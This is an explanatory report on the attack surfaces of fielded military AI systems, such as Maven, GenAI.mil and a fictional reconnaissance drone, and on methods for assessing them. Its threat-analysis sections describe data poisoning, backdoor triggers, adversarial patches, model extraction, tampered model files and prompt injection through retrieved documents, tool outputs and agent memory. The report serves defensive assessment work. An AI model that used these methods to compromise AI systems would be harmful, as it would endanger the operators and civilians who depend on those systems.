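# Attack surfaces of fielded military AI systems and how their vulnerabilities could be formally assessed

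## What an attack surface is and which AI systems militaries have fielded

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from drafting memos to choosing what to bomb. The software takes in camera images, radar returns, intercepted signals or written reports and produces an output that a person or another machine acts on, such as a box drawn round a vehicle on a screen or a ranked list of targets. Like all software, it has flaws that an opponent can exploit, but some of them are not found in ordinary software. A trained model's behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by an engineer, and nobody can yet inspect a large model and work out how it will respond to an input unlike any in its training.

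The attack surface of such a system is all the points at which an adversary can influence it or take information from it. In an office computer, those points include the network connection, email attachments and the supplier's updates. A trained model adds its training data, which an adversary may have tampered with before the developer collected it, and its sensor inputs, which an adversary can partly control by changing what the sensors observe. The example drone, an invented case, is a small reconnaissance aircraft with an object detector that the manufacturer adapted from a public model. An enemy can reach it through the radio link, the satellite navigation signal, the software updates or the public model. The enemy can also influence the detector without a computer, by putting a tarpaulin over the truck the drone is looking for.

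In a 2025 essay for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Shaza Arif lists sensors, communication links and the places where people store and label data as targets. Arif also sorts attacks by method. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's inputs during use without altering the model. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries the model repeatedly to draw out sensitive information.

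A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could exploit at some point on the attack surface. The example drone's camera is part of the attack surface whenever the drone is flying, but it is a vulnerability only if the enemy can change the scene in a way that makes the detector miss the truck. Whether the enemy can do this depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can reach and know. One threat model might describe an infantry platoon with paint and netting, and another an intelligence service with an informant at the firm that labelled the training images. A drone that can resist the platoon may still be vulnerable to the intelligence service, so calling a system secure means little without specifying a threat model.

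Failures also happen without an adversary. The drone's failure is accidental if it misses the truck because of fog, and induced if it misses because the crew wrapped the truck in a pattern they had already tested on the same public model. The drone's recording may look much the same in both cases, but the failures differ in frequency and timing. Fog depends on the weather, while the crew can wrap the truck every time, including on the day that matters most, and tell every other crew how to do it. Trials in ordinary conditions can therefore give a fair estimate of how often accidental failures will happen, but not of how often induced ones will. The two kinds can overlap, because an enemy who knows that the detector fails in fog can wait for fog. In The Forge, Arif also warns that commanders who mistake corrupted data for reliable data may escalate a conflict that neither side meant to escalate.

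### Perception and navigation in drones and ground vehicles

A fielded system is one that military units use for real work, not a laboratory prototype. The AI systems used closest to the enemy run on drones and ground vehicles. The model runs on a small onboard computer because the link to a base may be weak or jammed. The vehicle's manufacturer or its software contractor usually builds the model, often by adapting a public one. Some of these models mark objects in the video for a human operator. Others steer the vehicle by keeping it on a track, holding a drone's position when satellite navigation drops out, or keeping the drone pointed at a target after the pilot has lost the video feed.

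It is hard to establish how many such vehicles are in service, because the published figures are mostly budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) puts the first dedicated AI and autonomy line in the US defence budget, for fiscal year 2026, at $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion goes to unmanned aircraft. It also cites a Congressional Research Service count of more than 685 AI projects tied to weapons systems. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, ranks AI in warfighting systems above its uses in offices and intelligence, and describes the Drone Dominance programme as part of the push. The Pentagon wants $53.6 billion for that programme, though one analyst cited in Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in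 Palantalk* (2026) thinks Congress may grant only a fraction. These sums can't be converted into a number of aircraft with a trained model on board, because a drone that a human pilot flies by remote control from start to finish counts towards the same budget line.

### Targeting and command software

Much more is publicly known about the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI command software. It began in April 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The American data company Palantir took over and built a full command platform.

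Tom's Hardware describes how Maven turns sensor data into weapon recommendations. The system draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. Computer-vision models detect and classify objects, and the screen shows potential targets in yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another component then proposes a weapon and munition for each target. Maven also takes in text. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives an official figure of about 6 million pages a day.

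Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. How carefully humans can check the targets depends on the pace. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then oversaw Maven, has claimed 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly does with about 20 people what once took a cell of 2,000. If 20 people did nothing but handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. The two figures may not describe the same operation, so this is only a rough indication of how well human approval would catch an error caused by an attacker.

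Use of Maven has grown fast. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* (2025) reported 20,000 active users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Between those two dates, the United States fought Operation Epic Fury, its campaign in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the operation. That figure does not show how many of Maven's detections were correct.

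Officers also use Maven for work other than targeting. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports an interview with an official of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Engineers on the command's operations floor built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the campaign, with 24 hours to produce each first version. About half are still in use, including one that collects and summarises State Department cables. The count comes from that official alone, but it shows why a list of Maven's attack surface has to be updated as applications are added.

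Maven has also spread to Europe. NATO declared its version fully operational on 30 June 2026, and staff at the alliance's military headquarters use it to follow Russian troop movements, according to *ИИ вместо тысяч аналитиков* (2026), in which the Latvian outlet bb.lv relays The Times. Poland has bought Maven for its own forces, as Adamowski reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). caleaeuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) puts the contract at about $300 million over five years and reports the Polish defence minister's assurance that only the Polish armed forces will hold the access keys, servers and information. Palantir still supplies the code, however, and France and Germany worry about depending on one American supplier. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.

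### Language models and agents on military networks

GenAI.mil is a portal through which US service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT by the end of August 2026, with ChatGPT added after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). All three are foundation models, which are large models that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has voiced concern about the Pentagon's growing dependence on private software that was not designed for military use, according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*.

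Most of the output is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award packages, and places the portal at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security tier for sensitive but unclassified data. Gemini on the portal draws on cached Google search results to limit invented answers. Some users complain that this lets in unreliable material. It also lets in text written by strangers, which could be used for prompt injection, where a language model treats words in a document it reads as an instruction.

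Personnel have also built more than 100,000 agents on the portal. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with access to tools or data. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one from the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber-security workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the captain whose team made it. An error in that workflow could leave a network open to attack.

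Reports differ on how many people use the portal. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes Mazol as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) relays a higher count from the same days in September. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since Stanley had already given the figure of 1.7 million around the start of July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By either count, more than half of the department has tried the portal.

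It is less clear whether the portal is available on classified networks. Edwards cites a report that it already hosted models at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the tiers for classified data. More than two months later, Mazol described the move to secret and top-secret networks as still to come, which suggests that ordinary users did not yet have access there. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have a joint task force working on the top-secret deployment.

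### Who is involved, and who may see what

Several parties develop, approve and use a fielded system. A model developer trains the model, and an integrator connects it to data feeds, other software and screens. A programme office sets the requirements and controls the budget, testers check the result, an authorising official accepts the security risk, and an operator uses the system. Palantir is the integrator for Maven, but other companies also supply models. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the software used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The contractor ECS has delivered 1,500 models to the programme and validated 2,000, according to ExecutiveBiz's *ECS’ John Heneghan on Supporting NGA’s Maven Program*.

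In a letter of 9 March 2026, the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a stable line in the budget. He moved its oversight from NGA to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and gave future contracting to the Army. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed that office in November. Many American documents now use "SI" instead of "AI" for the same programmes.

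Testing can mean very different things. NGA set formal criteria for models that analyse imagery, with a standard model card (a short document that describes a model), and had accredited two models by May 2025. ECS, which also supplies models, counts its validated models in the thousands, so its validation cannot be the same kind of check as NGA's accreditation. Soldiers who build their own agents are both operators and integrators, and it is unclear who tests what they build. Caine has argued that purchasing rules written for fixed hardware leave gaps in accountability when software that keeps changing fails.

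Secrecy rules divide these people further. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security, and it keeps separate networks for the higher levels, SIPRNet for secret and JWICS for top secret. Special access programmes add tighter limits. A clearance makes a person eligible for information at a given level, but they must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that Marines may hold Maven accounts only on networks they have permission to use.

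Classification complicates security testing. A company's engineers may never see how their own model fails on a secret network, and a tester with a top-secret clearance may have no need-to-know for the sensor data that would explain the failure. Classification is also hard to apply to AI output. At a November 2026 conference, Garrett Lee, a vice president at the technology company Broadcom, gave the hypothetical example of a model that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records, each properly protected, and could produce an assessment of which units are about to become vulnerable. No single document would contain that assessment, so nobody would have classified it. Broadcom sells security products, but the argument does not depend on Lee's authority.

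An authorization to operate is an official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let the system run on a network. The official reviews evidence about the system's protections and known weaknesses, weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system, and then approves it, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. The decision applies to one system in one setting. It does not certify that the model is accurate, so an authorized detector may still miss a truck under a tarpaulin.

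Approvals can take up to 18 months, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the Pentagon is looking for ways to shorten them. One pilot gives part of the compliance paperwork to AI agents. Transportation Command's engineers had only 24 hours to produce a working tool, so the new tools presumably ran under an authorization that Maven already held. If so, the attack surface grew by about 33 applications in two weeks under an approval that an official had granted before any of them existed.

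Public evidence on all these systems is thin, and most of it is American. When reporters asked in November 2026 whether intruders had breached the Air Force's Cloud One platform, the Pentagon answered that it does not comment on the status of its networks, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026). Figures for users and hours saved come from vendors and from officials speaking at conferences, and outsiders can seldom check them. The United States at least has public budget disputes, congressional testimony and a trade press that attends the conferences, whereas NATO's announcement about Maven left out the name of the company that built it, as bb.lv notes. Officials with full access may not know much more, since DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, judges the operational risks to be largely unknown.

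## Threat analysis: where a military AI system can be attacked

DARPA's judgement that the operational risks are largely unknown comes from Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme it set up to measure them. SABER pays for a red team, a group that attacks a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, showed would-be contractors a diagram that marks eight points where such a team could attack, between a system's surroundings and its output. According to DARPA's solicitation of the same title (2025), the diagram depicts a drone with several sensors and an object detector that identifies targets from the air.

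The example drone is a simpler aircraft of the same kind, and all its details are fictional. It carries a colour camera and a thermal camera. Its detector runs on a small graphics processor and is a public model that the manufacturer fine-tuned on images labelled by a subcontractor. Units send their flight recordings back to the manufacturer, which retrains the detector on them every few months. Technicians at an army depot then load the new version onto each drone from a laptop.

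### Eight points between the scene and the screen

In Bastian's diagram, sensors record the surroundings, and a data pipeline takes in the recordings, stores them, and selects and prepares those worth keeping. Developers train a model on this data, evaluate it, and package it as a file that the drone's hardware can run. Other software sends the file to the drone, where an inference engine runs the model on live sensor data.

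An enemy can affect the training data by changing the scenes that the drones film. This requires control of ground that the drones fly over, but no access to a computer. The detector will learn something false if the curators keep the footage, the labellers accept it and the developers train on it. Those are large assumptions, and the last may not hold even in DARPA's own exercises. The agency's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives bidders no guarantee that the teams defending the systems will retrain on data that the red team has poisoned.

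The sensors are another target. An attacker can interfere with them from outside, using a light source or transmitter within range, or from inside, through access to the factory or the camera's built-in software. Either method corrupts or blocks the sensor's data, both in flight and in training recordings. The example drone's two cameras make this harder, since a light that dazzles the colour camera may leave the thermal one unaffected. DARPA tells bidders to plan for effects on several sensors.

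Recordings then travel from the sensor to the data store by radio link or memory card, and an attacker who can reach either can corrupt some recordings and substitute others. An attacker with access to the database, through a stolen password or a recruited employee, can choose individual images and labels to alter. DARPA's solicitation gives the example of an intruder who alters a store of retraining data so that the model does worse in one environment while still performing well on test ranges. If someone did that to the example drone, it might pass every trial in the desert and then miss trucks in a birch forest.

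To tamper with the model, an attacker needs write access to its file at some stage, whether on the public site that hosts the base model, the manufacturer's training server or the depot laptop. The attacker can then replace the file or alter the weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. Some model files can also run ordinary malware when a computer loads them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that more than 100 such models were found on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still being found a year later. Engineers often store a detector's weights with less precision to fit it onto a small processor, and Smith and Ingram also cite experiments in which this rounding triggered hidden misbehaviour. A test of the full-precision version could miss this misbehaviour.

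In flight, the detector depends on its inference feed, the data that reaches the model while it runs. An attacker who degrades the feed can make the detector report late, wrongly or not at all. On the example drone, where cameras and model share one airframe, this mostly requires malicious code on the onboard computer. If the model ran at a base and the video arrived by radio, a jammer within range might be enough. Neither attack changes the model file, so checking the file would not reveal the attack.

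An attacker can also change the scene that the drone records. A crew with access to the truck can attach an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a model err. They can also display the trigger for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an accomplice has already trained into the detector through poisoning. Either is meant to make the detector miss the truck or misclassify it. Designing a patch requires knowledge of the detector or a similar model. Both attacks must also work outdoors, and DARPA lists viewing angle, light, weather and glare among the obstacles to using a patch there. Because the drone's recordings are used for retraining, even a patch that fails may end up in the training data for the detector's next version.

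An attacker can learn how to design a patch by probing the detector. Anyone who can submit images and see the detector's outputs, or who recovers a crashed drone, may be able to build an approximate copy of the model or reconstruct some of its training data. Probing does not change the drone's performance, so the unit may never notice. The attacker can then test patches on the copy at leisure, and the training images may be secret.

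DARPA plans to vary how much its red team knows about each target. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's design and weights. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box access lies between these. DARPA's answers to bidders also mention hidden-box access without defining it. The bidder who asked about it called it "no box", which suggests that the attacker cannot query the model at all. In the drone example, the enemy starts out unable to query the detector but can download the public model it is based on. If a drone comes down intact in enemy-held territory, they gain close to white-box access.

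### Conventional means and AI effects

Bastian also sorts attacks by the attacker's means and the effect on the target. SABER covers only the top row of the table below. The cases in the cells are hypothetical and apply to the example drone.

| | Cyber or electronic-warfare means | AI means |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect (in scope) | An intruder alters the detector's weights | A crew fixes a patch designed against the detector to a truck |
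| Conventional effect (out of scope) | A jammer cuts the pilot's control link | An attacker uses a language model to write malware that wipes the depot's computers |

DARPA uses "AI effect" to mean an effect that lets an attacker manipulate the output of an AI-enabled system, degrading or denying its operation. A conventional intrusion can have such an effect because a model is a file on a computer. Anyone who can write to that file, to its inputs or to the software that runs it can change the model's output without knowing any machine learning. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories consider this route often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, assuming the intruder already has access to the system. Such an intruder may also have goals that ordinary security testers do not look for, such as slowing the model down or flooding the operator with false alarms.

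The boundary between the rows can look arbitrary because the table divides attacks by who tests them, not by how much harm they do. An intruder who makes an autonomous vehicle swerve by altering its weights or sensor input is within SABER's scope, while one who takes over the steering directly is outside it, even though the result is the same. DARPA also includes cases where an output is correct by some objective measure but still brings the system down because of a weakness in the software that receives it.

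If separate teams test the two rows, both can miss a weakness that involves both rows. A cyber team might rate a flaw in the example drone's depot laptop as minor because the laptop holds no secrets, and an AI team might never look at laptops. Yet that laptop can overwrite the detector on every drone that passes through the depot. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues for merging cyber and AI red teams, partly because AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. A supplier can correct a faulty library with an update, but a detector that a printed pattern can fool may need retraining, and the new version may have weaknesses of its own.

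### Text as a way in

SABER deals with models that interpret sensor data, and DARPA told bidders that language models are outside its scope. In outline, the eight points still apply to GenAI.mil and to Maven's text functions, which also have training data, model files and a live feed. These systems differ from a drone most in their live feed. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists what can enter a language model's input besides the user's question: the conversation history, retrieved documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the results those tools return. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, so adding a few sentences to something the system will read can be enough for an attack, even if the attacker has not broken in or seen the question.

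Retrieved documents, such as the cached search results that Gemini uses on GenAI.mil, give the largest number of strangers a chance to plant text that steers the model. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in how the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot used retrieved documents, which could have let an attacker extract an organisation's data. Tool outputs carry a similar risk. For example, an agent that sorts security logs reads text that intruders can get into those logs. Memory makes the effect last, because a planted sentence saved in an agent's notes can steer later tasks after the original document is gone.

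TechInformed reports that the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have issued joint guidance on AI agents, with a focus on critical infrastructure and defence. According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, the agencies treat each agent as having its own model, input stream, tools, permissions, data sources and memory. GenAI.mil has more than 100,000 agents, so a manual inventory of these components would be out of date before it was complete.

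An attacker can also target the ordinary server software around the model, whose faults are mostly mundane. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes servers that run without a password, configuration files that expose access keys, and gateway libraries that carry every request to a model. An attacker who compromises such a library can put malicious code in the path of all those requests.

### Starting from attacks or from assets

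To assess a particular system, an analyst can begin with a catalogue of known attacks. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, arranges techniques by the stage of an attack at which an adversary uses them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of supply-chain threat alone. For each entry, the analyst asks whether an attacker could carry out every step against the system. Catalogues are a good source of ideas because they draw on what attackers and researchers have already done. But the analyst has to re-examine the system for each new attack, and needs to see inside every part of it.

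Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose starting with the assets worth protecting, which they divide into eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, the model's parameters, the settings that govern its design and training, the criteria for testing and monitoring it, and the results of those checks. Test results are included because an enemy could exploit a report on where the detector fails. For each asset, the analyst records which of nine capabilities an attacker could have: four degrees of reading, four degrees of writing, and withholding the asset altogether.

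The worked example is a backdoor in an image classifier. The attacker must be able to add material to the training data, though not necessarily to read the rest of it, and to make limited changes to what the model sees in use. On the example drone, a labeller at the subcontractor could plant the images and a truck crew could paint the trigger on the truck, so an enemy who controls both meets the requirements. The analyst records these capabilities once, then compares the requirements of each newly published attack with that record instead of examining the whole drone again.

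The record can also cover components that nobody at the manufacturer can inspect. For the public base model, the analyst records an assumption about what an attacker may have done to it and justifies that assumption, for example with the developer's reputation or evidence of the model's origin. Reputation is a weak reason in a military setting, because a foreign intelligence service would rather tamper with a model that everyone trusts. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate their method on an office search assistant and a programming agent, but do not measure whether it finds more weaknesses than a catalogue does. They recommend combining the two. For the example drone, it makes sense to begin with the assets, because the firms that supply its parts will not show each other their internal systems, and then to use a catalogue to look for omissions.

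The record might start with the ten components below. All the entries are fictional.

| Component | Owner | What is documented | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and thermal cameras | Camera supplier until delivery, then the army | Part numbers, version of built-in software | Factory staff; enemy units within sight of the drone |
| Public base model | Outside developer | Name and version, but not its training data | The developer's staff; anyone who takes over the developer's account |
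| Training images | Manufacturer | Dates and places of recording | The manufacturer's data staff; enemy units in the filmed areas |
| Labels | Labelling subcontractor | Instructions and error rate, but not who labelled what | The subcontractor's staff and anyone who recruits them |
| Retraining data store | Manufacturer, on a rented cloud service | Account list and access log | Account holders; the cloud provider; holders of stolen passwords |
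| Training code and libraries | Manufacturer and outside programmers | Main libraries, but not the libraries they depend on | The manufacturer's engineers; maintainers of any library |
| Packaged detector | Manufacturer | Version number and test scores | Intruders on the build server; anyone who recovers a crashed drone |
| Onboard computer | Chip maker until delivery, then the army | Model and serial number | Factory and depot staff; anyone who recovers a crashed drone |
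| Depot update laptop | Army | Serial number and list of users | Technicians; anyone whose memory stick they plug in |
| Radio and satellite navigation receivers | Army | Frequencies and encryption settings | Enemy transmitters within range |

The army owns only part of what determines the detector's behaviour, and gaps in the third column limit what an analyst can put in the fourth. For example, without a record of who labelled an image, the analyst cannot identify who could have mislabelled it.

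### Why a list is not a map

A single attack can combine several of the ten problems that the table lists separately. *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 Microsoft post by John Lambert, criticises network defenders for treating assets separately when trust and access link them, so that an intruder can use one to reach the next. An enemy of the example drone could recover a crashed aircraft, copy the detector from its computer, use the copy to design a patch, and put the patch on trucks. No single row describes this attack, because it starts with the onboard computer and the packaged detector, which have separate rows, and ends in the field.

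The number of combinations rises much faster than the number of components. Ten components make 45 pairs, while twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Most of these combinations offer no route for an attack. The camera supplier, for example, cannot change the labels. The analyst can rule these out by drawing an arrow from each component to any other it can change, then following only the arrows.

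Knowing how a unit uses the system rules out more attack paths. *Securing the attack surface of AI-enabled systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2023) places possible attacks in the wider concept of operations and uses threat modelling to narrow them down to the likely ones. If units stopped sending footage back, for instance, images of enemy decoys could no longer enter the detector's training data. This analysis depends on an accurate diagram, though, and a technician who borrows an unlisted memory stick creates a path that the diagram doesn't show.

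*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in lists organised by attack type, stage or asset. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that advises electricity grid operators. An adversary alters a document that the assistant retrieves, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts the recommendation, and other tools reuse the bad information. A list would divide this event among prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception without showing why the error spread. A targeting cell could accept a bad recommendation in the same way if it had about a minute for each one, which is roughly the pace implied by published figures for Maven.

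Thapa and colleagues also warn that shared components can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same vulnerability. If another manufacturer built its detector on the same public model, a flaw in that model could affect both fleets, and neither firm's table would show it.

Even a complete map would not show which routes work. Suppose the backdoor route on the example drone has four steps: the curators keep the doctored images, the detector learns the trigger, the trigger survives packaging, and the detector responds to it on a muddy truck seen from the air. If each step had a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the route would work about two times in three. At 50% each, it would work one time in sixteen. The table gives no basis for choosing between these figures. Laboratory results help less than they seem to because, according to DARPA's solicitation, earlier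 research often assumes direct access to the model's inputs and full knowledge of its weights. DARPA therefore treats those results as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether attacks in practice come near it.

The map also doesn't show how much a successful attack would matter. An operator watching the same video may spot the truck that the detector missed, in which case the patch makes no difference, but an operator following the boxes from a dozen drones probably won't. DARPA intends to judge its red team partly by how far it degrades the decisions of the person supervising the system. Those decisions depend on workload, training and how far the operator trusts the detector when it shows an empty road, none of which are included in a component table.

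## Documents and audits: what is not recorded about components and data

The manufacturer of the example drone could fill some of the gaps in its component table with a few phone calls, but others would remain because the people who have the information will not share it or because nobody ever wrote it down. Engineers use the term traceability for a complete record of where every component, dataset and piece of labour in a system came from. Makers of aircraft parts keep such records so that, when a bolt cracks, an investigator can find the other bolts from the same batch. AI developers who find a mislabelled image can rarely identify the other images from the same batch.

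Civilian organisations have the same problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British technology firm Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, carried out before a workshop. About 14 of them (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, and people who attend a supply-chain workshop may worry about supply chains more than most.

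### Why the records have gaps

The largest gap in the records usually concerns the base model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run and test the model, but the weights contain no readable list of the images or web pages it was trained on. A developer that gathered its training data from the web may not know who made most of it. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Melina Beykou counts more than 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. A model on such a site may be adapted from an earlier one, so the drone's detector could be derived from the work of a developer the manufacturer has never heard of.

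Labelling is a second cause of gaps in the records. The subcontractor that labels the drone's images has a commercial reason to track its error rate, since the manufacturer pays for accurate labels, but little reason to record which employee drew which box. Language models also depend on people paid to rate their answers, because developers adjust the models to earn better ratings. A dishonest rater is harder to catch than a dishonest labeller, because a rating is only a preference, whereas an inspector can check a label against the picture.

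Software adds further gaps, because a program loads libraries that load other libraries, and the engineer who picks the first layer may never look at the rest. Attackers have already used widely shared packages to reach the projects that depend on them. Plexal and GCSCC point out that a buyer who rents a model as an online service may have little or no view of how the supplier built the model, what data it relies on and how the supplier updates it.

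Suppliers also have a right to withhold some of this information, because training data and methods are trade secrets. Security documents can be kept secret too. A spokesperson for the defence secretary's office told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that the Pentagon considers the information in cloud suppliers' security plans proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot normally compare what one company disclosed with what another left out.

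Subcontracting spreads the record across more firms. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a battlefield platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The American defence company Anduril leads one prototype team, and Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* names six partners, including Microsoft and Palantir. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that a year later the platform held more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. If a vendor works for Anduril and has no contract with the Army, the Army may have no direct right to see the vendor's records.

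Intermediaries can also leave a developer unaware of who uses its model. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* relays a Wired report that the Pentagon may have experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, when OpenAI's policy barred military use. Microsoft would not confirm it. If the report is right, OpenAI may not have known which military users to warn about a flaw in its model.

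Secrecy between programmes is the hardest cause to document from outside. Suppose two classified programmes had both adapted the drone's public base model, and testers in one found a flaw. Need-to-know rules could stop them from warning the other programme, which they might not know exists.

Agencies fail to share what they learn even without such barriers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed officials from several federal agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It found that the agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. GAO had already urged the Pentagon, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to improve how it inventories its AI. Without a reliable inventory, nobody can work out which systems share a component.

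Some records are missing because engineers were in a hurry. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. It sorts 31 types of AI debt into seven classes, one of which covers documentation and communication. Its main observation, that such debt can stay invisible until something fails, applies easily to military systems, although the review is about civilian ones.

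### The case for keeping commercial models out

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that these gaps may be reason enough to separate military AI from commercial foundation models. They start from the rule that developers of safety-critical systems document everything they make and use, so that they can guarantee that nobody has compromised any stage of the work.

An AI system consists largely of ordinary hardware and software, for which review procedures already exist. Its training data is unusual because it determines what the model does, and so takes the place of a written specification. A record of the system that covers the chips and code but not the data therefore omits the specification.

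Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial developers lack this part of the record. These developers train on datasets gathered from across the web, and researchers have shown that an attacker can get malicious examples into such datasets. The people who collect, label and rate the data could also plant a backdoor or degrade the model with bad feedback. Debates about human control of weapons usually concern the operator who approves a strike, and Khlaaf and her co-authors point out that these debates ignore the workers who shaped the model years earlier.

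Repairing the model afterwards would not be enough, according to the paper. A military customer can fine-tune a commercial model on its own data and add filters, but an attacker could bypass both. An enemy can also study the public version of the model and recover training data or parameters from its answers without direct access to the weights. The paper's claim that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models goes beyond the experimental evidence, because nobody has tested every model.

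The paper also argues that the personal data in commercial models creates a risk. Developers train these models on information about civilians that they have scraped or bought, and the same information is useful for surveillance and for choosing targets. An adversary with access to a model could use it against the people whose data it was trained on. The paper cites Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems used in Gaza, as a precedent for error-prone predictions from personal data, although neither is a foundation model.

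They conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI systems, and people's personal data, separate from commercial foundation models. They call for a traceability mandate for military AI, and for an assessment of whether armed forces could build their own foundation models without commercial sources. They concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe its outputs could still extract information from it.

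The step from the missing record to the separation is the most open to dispute. A gap in the record means nobody can rule out tampering, but it does not show how likely tampering is. The official who signs an authorization to operate accepts some risk, for conventional software as much as for AI. By that standard, the Pentagon would have to compare an untraced commercial model with the realistic alternative, a military-only model. That model would probably contain less knowledge, and it would still need chips, libraries and human raters from somewhere. The case for separation is much stronger for a model that nominates targets than for one that drafts award citations.

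*Mind the Gap* quotes the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. But the Pentagon now offers three of them to its whole workforce on GenAI.mil. When the Pentagon signed contracts with four suppliers of such models, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that proper testing and risk assessment take much longer than the contracts had allowed. The institute reproduces her comments.

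Khlaaf's example was Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler after its developer, xAI, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). No enemy was involved and the model's weights did not change, but the new prompt would still have made a buyer's record from the day of delivery out of date.

### Bills of materials and contract terms

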